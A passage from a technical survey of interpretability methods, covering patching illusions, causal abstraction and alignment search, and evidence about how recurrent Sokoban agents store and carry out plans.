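Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three hidden units to show how patching along a direction can mislead. On input x the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal, because the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is always zero. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced h₃. This happens because the direction combines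 h₁ and h₂, so the difference in h₁ between the two inputs moves h₂ away from zero and changes the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2-small on sentences about two people. Patching along one learned direction in the eighth feed-forward layer removed 46.7% of the gap between the scores of the two names, although patching the whole layer increased the gap by 8%. Something is probably wrong when a part has a much larger effect than the whole, so they removed the portion of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, and the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the token's main activation vector, to which every layer adds, had an effect of 140.7%, which fell to 127.5% after the equivalent step.

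Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this check would also reject sound directions. When they applied it to h₃ in the three-unit network, the output after the patch was 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, it gives 5, but so does the remaining part of the misleading direction. Because the network has only one output, the two remaining parts differ only in length, and the check can't distinguish the sound direction from the misleading one under either scaling. The objection is therefore right about the toy example, but it doesn't explain the contrast between the two directions in GPT-2.

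Wu and colleagues also pointed out that patching the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters when several components carry the same signal. A partial shift can also matter over many rollouts. The usual gap between the two names' scores is about 3.5, and halving it would raise the chance of sampling the wrong name instead of the right one from about 3% to 15%.

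To avoid arguing over individual cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Switching them off again showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect this dependence. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

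Liu and Chen's own test reruns the intervention while keeping each downstream feed-forward unit within the range it takes in normal runs with the same answer. If this reduces the score difference between the answers from 3 to 1, and a typical natural difference is 4, then unusual activity supplied (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 of the typical difference. The test worked well when the pathway drove individual units outside their usual range, but often performed close to chance when only the combination of values was unusual.

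Searching for a direction optimised to produce the desired answer made the problem worse. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of the successes from these searches went through the planted pathways when those pathways were of the kind the test detects well. In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes from standard patches and searches, and none when Liu and Chen copied a token's whole activation vector. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the test flagged about 30% of the search's successes on a grammar task when they barred it from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal.

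These low rates are reassuring only about unusual activity in single units, since the test caught at most 2.6% of successes that relied on unusual combinations. The test also covers only feed-forward units at the final token, so it would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention to later tokens. The effects of a patch on a long rollout often travel this way.

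## Testing whether a component carries a goal or plan: causal abstraction

If a patch changes where an agent ends up, the patched component matters, but several explanations of what it holds may predict the same change. Causal abstraction is a way to test these explanations. The researcher writes an explanation as a simple model, matches each of its variables to some part of the network, and checks whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part. The result depends heavily on which interventions the researcher tries and how flexible the matching is, and with enough flexibility almost any explanation can pass.

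### When a simple model matches a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) is the main statement of the theory. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. To study rollouts, we must also include the environment, with a separate copy of every variable for each step. For the corridor agent, the detailed model L has the variables g₀, m₀, x₀, g₁, m₁, x₁ and so on, up to the position x₂₀. A simpler model H of the same agent has two variables, the goal G and the final square F, and one mechanism, F = G.

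An alignment connects the two models. It gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, without overlaps, and a function that translates the group's values into values of the high-level variable. It ignores any low-level variable outside these groups. In the corridor, g₀ corresponds to G and x₂₀ to F, and both translations leave the number unchanged. Together, the translations form a map τ from states of L to states of H. They also determine a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, so that setting g₀ to 8 corresponds to setting G to 8. H is a causal abstraction of L under this alignment if

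τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

for every intervention i on L that has a counterpart in H. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the simple model. If we set g₀ to 8, the agent stops at square 8, which translates to F = 8. If we set G to 8, F is also 8.

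The condition covers only interventions that have a counterpart in H. Holding m at −1 sends the agent to −20, but H has no variable for m, so this result neither supports nor contradicts H.

*Causal Abstraction* includes an example close to the problem of long-run behaviour. Bubble sort passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until nothing changes. Geiger and colleagues first drop the variables for individual comparisons. For each place in the list, they then merge the values it takes over all the passes into one variable, whose value is a whole history, and keep only the value at which that history settles. The resulting model sorts a list in a single step. The same operations can reduce a rollout to its end point by dropping m, merging the positions into a path, and keeping only the square where the path settles. A rollout that never settles needs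 a fixed horizon instead. The theory also leaves out probability, so if a network samples its actions, the researcher has to fix the random numbers or compare distributions of outcomes.

### Four hypotheses about one component

Suppose a researcher doesn't know how a corridor agent works, but has found that copying a component c from one run into another can change the agent's next move. At least four hypotheses would explain this:

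- c stores the goal for the rest of the run.
- c holds the goal, but the agent reads it again from a sign on the wall and overwrites c at every step.
- c holds only the direction of travel, which the agent recomputes at every step from a goal stored elsewhere.
- c stores a plan in the form of a list of moves, such as "three to the right, then stay".

The researcher now records c at the start of a source run, which has goal 3 and begins at square 0. The base run has goal 5 and begins at either square 0 or square 4. The researcher copies the recorded c into the base run once, at the first step, and lets the agent continue.

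| What c holds | Base at 0: next move | Base at 0: final square | Base at 4: next move | Base at 4: final square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | right | 3 | left | 3 |
| Goal refreshed at every step | right | 5 | left | 5 |
| Direction of travel | right | 5 | right | 5 |
| List of moves | right | 3 | right | 7 |

From square 0, every hypothesis predicts a move to the right, so a next-step test can't distinguish them, however often the researcher repeats it. Running the rollout to the end distinguishes a stored goal from a direction of travel, because the agent ends at 3 if it has a stored goal and keeps heading for 5 if it has a direction. A next-step test from square 4 does better, but it still can't distinguish a stored goal from a refreshed one, or a direction from a list of moves. Only recording both the next move and the final square, starting from square 4, gives a different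 result for each hypothesis.

Researchers call this kind of patching an interchange intervention. Unlike in ordinary patching, the simple model predicts the result of each swap in advance. In a maze, it can predict the path as well as the end point. When two equally short routes lead to the same square, we can predict which one the agent will take after the swap if the component stores a route, but only where it will end up if the component stores a goal.

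### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the network's outcome matches the simple model's prediction:

IIA = (number of swaps with the predicted outcome) / (number of swaps tested).

Suppose the corridor runs all start at square 0 and have goals of −5, −3, 3 or 5, which gives 16 combinations of base and source. If c holds only the direction of travel, the hypothesis that it stores the goal still predicts every next move correctly, for an IIA of 100%. On the final square, the hypothesis is correct for only 4 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 25%, and in those four pairs both runs have the same goal. Swaps between runs with the same goal change nothing that matters, so it is better to report them separately, which leaves a final-square IIA of zero for the other 12 pairs.

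The figure therefore depends on the choice of swaps, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines it as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions.

In a small enough problem, a researcher can test every swap. A common example is hierarchical equality, where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so each of the two intermediate variables has 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and every swap has the predicted result.

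Researchers don't know in advance which activations mean "equal", so they label each activation with the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. The labelling fails if two inputs produce the same activation but need different labels. In the corridor, m is +1 at the first step whether the goal is 3 or 5, so no translation of m can recover the goal. Checking for such conflicts rarely rules anything out in a trained network, because two inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations.

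### Learning which subspace to swap

The variables of an algorithm rarely correspond to single units in a trained network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that is small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

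h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂,  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,  output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8.

A positive output means "true". The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden state is the input rotated by 20°. The algorithm under test stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, and outputs "true" if both are 1.

Suppose we align V₁ with h₁ and swap its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm predicts "true", because V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ is already 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which means "false". This is the only mismatch among the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%, even though the alignment is wrong. A network that always answered "false" would score 75%, so a high IIA is weak evidence for an alignment without a baseline for comparison.

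Rotating the hidden state back by 20° recovers the two inputs. In these coordinates the swap turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of 0.08, which means "true". All 16 combinations now match.

In a larger network the right rotation is unknown, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues learn it with a method they call distributed alignment search:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k to swap.
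2. Start with a random rotation R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both hidden states. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and finish the run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more likely. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
5. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

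With Rᵀ for the reverse rotation, the edited state is

h′ = Rᵀ[first k coordinates of R·h_source, remaining coordinates of R·h_base].

The remaining coordinates can hold other variables or, according to Grant and colleagues, activity irrelevant to the behaviour. A later version of the method, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

The method reached 100% IIA on a network trained for hierarchical equality and on a language task, where a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For the language task, the algorithm under test had a variable for the relation between the two words, such as whether "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace that seemed to hold this relation consisted of two parts, each holding the identity of one word, so the model had not yet computed the relation there. The equality variables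 in the first task did not split this way.

The same mistake is possible with goals. A subspace that behaves like "direction of travel" might hold the goal and the current position separately, and the network might compare them only in a later layer. A researcher who stopped at a perfect IIA for direction would miss a component that stores the goal, so it is worth checking whether the subspace contains smaller parts that can be swapped on their own.

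Step 4 requires a gradient from the outcome back to R. In a rollout, the sampling of actions and the environment usually block that gradient, so it is more practical to train R on next-step predictions and then test it on complete rollouts. If all the training runs start at square 0, swapping g and swapping m work equally well, and the search may return either. Adding starting squares between the goals makes swapping m fail, because the right move then depends on where the base agent stands.

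### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Geiger and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* against building it in, since a network might store some variables in a non-linear form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from hidden states to variables can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

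1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
4. The algorithm's variables fit onto separate neurons in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

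These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random real-valued weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer, but two inputs, A and B, are enough to show the idea. Their hidden states differ, so an invertible map can send them to (v_A, r_A) and (v_B, r_B), where v is the value of the algorithm's variable and r identifies the input. If v_A and v_B differ, swapping v gives the combination (v_B, r_A). No real input produces this combination, so the hidden state it maps back to can still be chosen. The third assumption guarantees that some hidden state leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, so the inverse map can send the combination there. Doing this for every swap gives a perfect IIA.

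The map is then a lookup table of the right answers. For the corridor agent with four possible goals, it would need an entry for each of the 12 swaps between different goals. It requires only that each of the four squares has some hidden state that leads to it, which would be true however the agent represents its goal.

Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples. They tested whether this was possible by replacing the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network of up to ten layers.

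The first task was hierarchical equality, using vectors instead of shapes and a three-layer network with 16 units per layer. With linear maps, IIA for the equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the variables' apparent location depended on the kind of map. The most complex map still reached more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing.

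For one algorithm, whose only inner variable was a copy of the first input, IIA stayed near 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their non-linear map, because the hidden states seemed to contain the information.

The second task was to fill in the right name in sentences about two people, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Only models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was near-perfect even before training. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

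An untrained network violates the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover these results. The maps had learned from the algorithm's answers and made up for what the network couldn't do. A linear map may miss variables that the network stores in a non-linear form, but a sufficiently powerful non-linear map will succeed whether or not the network uses the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

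### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, and the Pythia results give this some support, because the linear map's IIA followed the model's actual performance during training. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. But the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy without intervention, which suggests that the linear map had also partly learned the task. The same comparison is useful for rollouts. If an agent reaches its own goal in 60% of normal runs but a swapped-in goal in 90%, the map may be contributing something the agent lacks.

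*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can also support false explanations. A parasite feature joins two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. The paper's thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. It then adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the neuron can't affect anything.

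A swap can make this neuron appear to control the verb, as a numerical example shows. Let e be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let n be the model's value for grammatical number. The model writes "is" when n is below zero and "are" when n is above zero. Both words are singular, so n is −0.5 for each. The states (e, n) are then (−1, −0.5) for the base sentence about a man and (1, −0.5) for the source sentence about a woman. Their difference is (2, 0), but a swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 transfers only the part that lies along the diagonal, which is (1, 1). The edited state is (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are", and the subject's gender seems to control the number of the verb.

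Swapping only e or only n has no effect, because the model doesn't use e and n is the same in both sentences. Unedited runs would also show that this explanation is false, since the model writes "is" after both "man" and "woman". In the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, the output changed through a direction that is inactive on normal inputs. Here, the model uses n all the time, so looking for unusual activity may not help. *Parasite Features* reports actual examples from grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, found with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

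### Testing the map on something new

A map that acts as a lookup table has no entries for cases outside its training data, so testing it on new cases is more informative than testing it on familiar ones. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the map's IIA was low. But their maps did generalise to new sentences that used familiar names. An ordinary random split between training and test examples would therefore not have exposed the problem, because the test has to vary whatever the map might have memorised.

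For the corridor agent, that means learning the map with goals −5, −3, 3 and 5 and then swapping in a state from a run with goal 8. The researcher should also use new starting squares and a longer horizon. If the agent goes to 8 each time, a memorised table is no longer a plausible explanation.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) also takes the view that the debate over which maps to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction. It places the debate in a much older dispute about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to the computer's states that preserved the transitions between them. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this standard would count far too many systems as carrying out a given computation.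 Causal abstraction is stricter because the match must also hold under interventions, but the theorem shows that this isn't strict enough if the map is unrestricted.

A researcher could also prefer the simplest map that works, or report how accuracy rises as maps become more complex. Researchers who train probes faced the same choice years earlier, because a complex probe can memorise a property that the network doesn't represent in any useful way. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or how long a description it needs, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say that the debate was never settled. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is an easy partial remedy. The eight-layer map was near-perfect on both, so its success on the trained model isn't evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

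### Several explanations for one network

Even with a sensible map, more than one explanation may pass the test. For example, component c might store the distance still to go, which is three squares to the right at the start of the source run. Copying this value into a base run would take the agent from 0 to 3 or from 4 to 7, exactly as a list of moves would. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher could push the agent back one square on its way from 4. If the agent updates the distance from its actual position, it still reaches 7, but if it follows a list of moves, it stops at 6.

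Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is by listing every candidate explanation for very small networks. One strategy they considered is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret what it computes. In a network that computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. For the same network, they found 159 perfect mappings of this kind.

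The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to perform more tasks. Very small networks may not be representative, but the growth with size gives little reason to expect unique explanations in large networks.

Exclusive or also shows why simplicity may not single out one explanation. One algorithm can compute whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then answer "true" if the first condition holds and the second does not. Another can compute whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then answer "true" if either condition holds. Both have two intermediate variables, and which one is simpler depends on which operations count as basic.

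Both the algorithm and the location of its variables can be ambiguous. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment between a given pair of models is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. So a good match between the two models is not enough to support a claim such as "the goal is in these 16 dimensions of layer 12".

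How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and change behaviour. That may be enough for someone who only wants to redirect an agent, but not for someone who wants to know how it will respond to an untested obstacle, because a stored distance and a list of moves lead to different predictions.

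### Starting from the answers

Distributed alignment search requires researchers to write a complete algorithm before studying the network. But the IIA calculation uses only the algorithm's answer after each swap, not the steps that produced it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) therefore does without the algorithm. The researcher specifies only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. The method then learns a linear subspace, called a carrier, such that swapping its contents changes the model's answers according to that rule.

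One of their examples is a multiple-choice question with the options labelled X, C, P and A. The variable of interest is the position of the correct option. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. These probabilities add up to 0.85, and dividing each by this total gives the model's "reading", (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which favours the second position. If the source question favours the fourth position, swapping the carrier should make the model answer A instead of C. The method adjusts the subspace until the readings after a swap match those specified by the rule.

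Since the readings come from the model itself, the researcher doesn't need to know the right answers. On science questions, the learned subspace followed the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the right answers did. On a standard benchmark for locating variables, the method performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data. Muratore and Mathis also trained carriers to produce a chosen answer without a source prompt, which worked on 94.8% of held-out requests. They kept the subspace linear because of the problem with unrestricted maps.

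This approach is promising for long-run behaviour because it is often easier to list the possible outcomes of a rollout than to write an algorithm for a whole agent. For the corridor agent, the list would contain the possible final squares, and the rule would be that the agent ends at the source run's goal. The researcher would have to estimate the probabilities by running many rollouts, which is much slower than reading them from the model's output. The choice of starting squares would matter as much as before, because if every run began at square 0, a carrier that held a list of moves would satisfy the rule as well as one that held the goal.

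## Worked cases: plans and goals in game-playing agents

Games are useful for finding a component that holds a goal or a list of moves, because researchers can enumerate the possible outcomes and replay a level repeatedly. The most detailed studies concern agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These agents form plans that a researcher can read and edit, but an edit that reliably changes the next move may not change how the level ends.

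### The puzzle and the agent

The playable area in these studies is 8 × 8 squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square. The level is solved when every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The right move therefore often depends on what has to happen dozens of steps later.

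The agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It carries an internal state from one step to the next. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with the same layout as the board. Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters to play the game. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. They gave it neither the rules nor a search procedure. It learned to solve 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. Making it stand still for six steps at the start raised its success rate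 by 4.7%, which suggests that it uses the extra steps for useful computation.

### Reading the planned moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each label could be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on the rest of the game, so the researchers had to let each game finish before labelling its steps.

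They trained linear probes to predict these labels. The probe for a square received only the 32 values at that square in one layer, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the agent stores information about a square at the matching position in its state.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move. In some levels the researchers added a wall across the planned route mid-game, and within a few steps the arrows showed a way round it.

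### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether these arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short one. In one set of 200 levels, the agent had two routes to the area with the boxes. In another 200, there were two routes along which it could push a box. The researchers edited the state g at a square (x, y) by adding the probe's vector for the value they wanted:

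g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w.

They added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained, random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
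|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better, but the random ones did surprisingly well for vectors with no meaning. The random probes' results also varied widely. For agent routes at layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of them must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route acts as an obstacle. If so, disruption may also explain some of the trained probes' success, and the box routes at layer 3 are the clearest evidence that the content of the edit matters.

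The researchers added "never" to the short route at every step of the game and repeated the directional edit until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. Without the "never" part, the edits worked less often, especially for the agent's own route. The results therefore show that the readable plan influences the route all the way to the end of the level, but not that the agent would have stuck to the long route by itself.

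In a further 200 levels, the researchers stopped editing as soon as a particular box had moved. The box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Without edits, the agent pushed it onto that target every time, blocking the way to another box inside. Edits that marked the entrance as a square to walk through, or the box as one to push aside, allowed the agent to solve many of these levels. The effect outlasted the edits, but the change to the board can explain this, since moving the box out of the way leaves the corridor open whether or not the edited plan survives inside the network.

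The corridor levels also show that the same kind of information can matter in one layer and not in another. At layer 2, editing where the agent would walk worked well, while editing where it would push the box did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edits worked much better than the agent edits.

### What happens when the editing stops

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues made similar edits in difficult standard levels. If p is the probe's vector for a direction and h is the agent's state at the square, their edit was

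h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

The intervention raises the probe's score for that direction, h·p, to a chosen level α unless it is already higher. It also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

Editing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate was then 82.5%. Editing the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when success in any of the three directions counted.

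This looks like the opposite of Bush and colleagues' finding that agent routes were easier to change than box routes. The levels probably explain the difference. Bush and colleagues designed theirs to give the agent a long walk with a real choice of route. In ordinary play, much of the agent's movement is for pushing boxes, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues concluded that the planned box moves take priority.

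The researchers also stopped the edits partway through. In a level with two equally good routes, the unedited agent took three steps to the right, turned back and went left. A single edit at the first step made it commit to whichever route the researchers chose. In a nearly empty level, they edited the first four steps to send a box on a detour. The agent followed the detour for those four steps, then switched to a shorter path on the fifth. In most cases, the agent replaced a worse plan with a better one once the editing stopped.

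In the terms used earlier for recurrent networks, the two equal routes behave like two attractors, and a small push determines which one the agent reaches. The detour isn't an attractor, so the agent leaves it as soon as the intervention stops. A one-off edit of the same size to the same component can therefore have a large long-run effect in one level and none in another. Testing only levels with two equal routes would greatly overstate how firmly the edited plan controls the agent.

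Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues suggest another reason why the agent abandoned the edited plans. The edits changed only the square where the box or agent currently stood, so the rest of the state still described the old route.

The agent is still forming its plan in the first few steps, and it often walks in a small loop at the start of a level, apparently to gain time. Making it wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. As with the corridor agent after one reversed move, changing its actions usually did not change its later course.

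### Channels that store the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes by inspecting all 96 channels of the same agent by eye. In 20 of them, a high value at a square meant that the agent would push a box from that square in a particular direction. Another 10 did the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combined several directions. The researchers called these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight held only the next action, eight marked objects such as targets, and 21 had no clear meaning.

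To find out which channels store information over time, they ablated only each channel's memory. They set the channel's stored value to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation alone. The channel could still respond to the recent board and to other channels, but it lost anything carried over from earlier steps. They then measured how many medium-difficulty levels the agent solved.

| Channels whose memory the researchers erased | Number of channels | Drop in solve rate |
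|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row matters because erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37 simply by removing more. With equal numbers, erasing path channels still did about four times as much damage. However, the researchers matched only the number of channels, so the path channels may also have had larger values, which could make erasing them more damaging.

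The researchers also tried a blunter ablation, replacing the entire hidden state from the previous step with its average, and the agent solved no levels. This result is hard to interpret because the unfamiliar values alone could have caused the failure, whereas recomputing the channels from a real observation keeps their values closer to the normal range.

The agent also carries over a second set of values, called the cell state, and averaging it reduced the solve rate by only 21%. Bush and colleagues made their edits to the cell state of a separately trained agent, so the comparison is loose. Still, a researcher who wants a one-off edit to last should first check which part of the state the network relies on for memory.

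### Storing a plan and delivering a move

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also edited the channels directly at 10,000 steps from ordinary games. They counted an edit as successful if it could make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take.

| Channels edited | Next move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
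| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement only | 86.3% |
| Agent movement only | 53.2% |

The next-action channels belong to the group of 37 whose memory the agent could lose with little harm, although they look like the most important part of the agent in this table alone. Like the corridor agent's motor unit m, they are computed afresh before each move, so their old values hardly matter, but anyone who overwrites them controls the move. The path channels resemble the goal unit g in that the agent depends on what they have kept from earlier steps.

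This argument depends mainly on the memory test. Overwriting g with 8 doesn't change the corridor agent's first move, but editing the path channels changes the Sokoban agent's next move nearly nine times out of ten, because a stored list of moves includes the next one. A next-step score can therefore show that a channel can change the move, but not whether the channel stores the whole plan or only passes on its first step.

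Neither test shows that the path channels determine how a level ends. The erasure removes memory but leaves everything the channels can compute from the recent board, so it may understate their importance. It also only removes information, and a drop in the solve rate doesn't show which route that information described. The 99.7% figure covers only the next move. Nobody followed those games further to see whether the agent returned to its old plan, as it often did in the earlier study. Yao and colleagues describe a similar gap in research on world models, where earlier evaluations did not change an internal state once and then follow the effect on later predictions.

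A fuller test would be to write a complete alternative route into the path channels once, let the network run without further intervention, and record how the level ends. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues did something close to this in one level, after working out how the agent builds its plans.

### How plans grow

The agent's layers use small grids of weights called kernels, which compute each square's new value from that square and its neighbours. Some kernels extend the plan. If the "push right" channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates the same channel one square further right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates it one square further left, working back from the target.

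Suppose a box is at square 2 of a row and its target is at square 7. The agent needs "push right" to be active at squares 2 to 6. In a simplified version of the process, the network first activates square 2, because the box is there, and square 6, because it is next to the target. After one round of extension, squares 2, 3, 5 and 6 are active. A second round activates square 4, which completes the path. Extending only from the box would have taken four rounds.

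Other kernels start a turn in the plan by passing activity from one direction's channels to another's. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a plan tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Walls put negative values into the path channels. The kernels that extend a plan also spread these negative values back along it, which erases the dead end and lets another route develop.

The researchers tested this by making the negative values at obstacles positive. In one large level, the agent's plan then ran straight through a wall. They repeated the edit at points in 512 levels where part of a plan had collapsed next to a negative value. The edit prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for near-future moves. The lower figure is unsurprising because near-future plans also disappear for another reason.

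When two directions are active at the same square, they compete. Each reduces the other, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right. Normally one route suppressed the other within a couple of steps. After the researchers set the weights connecting the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

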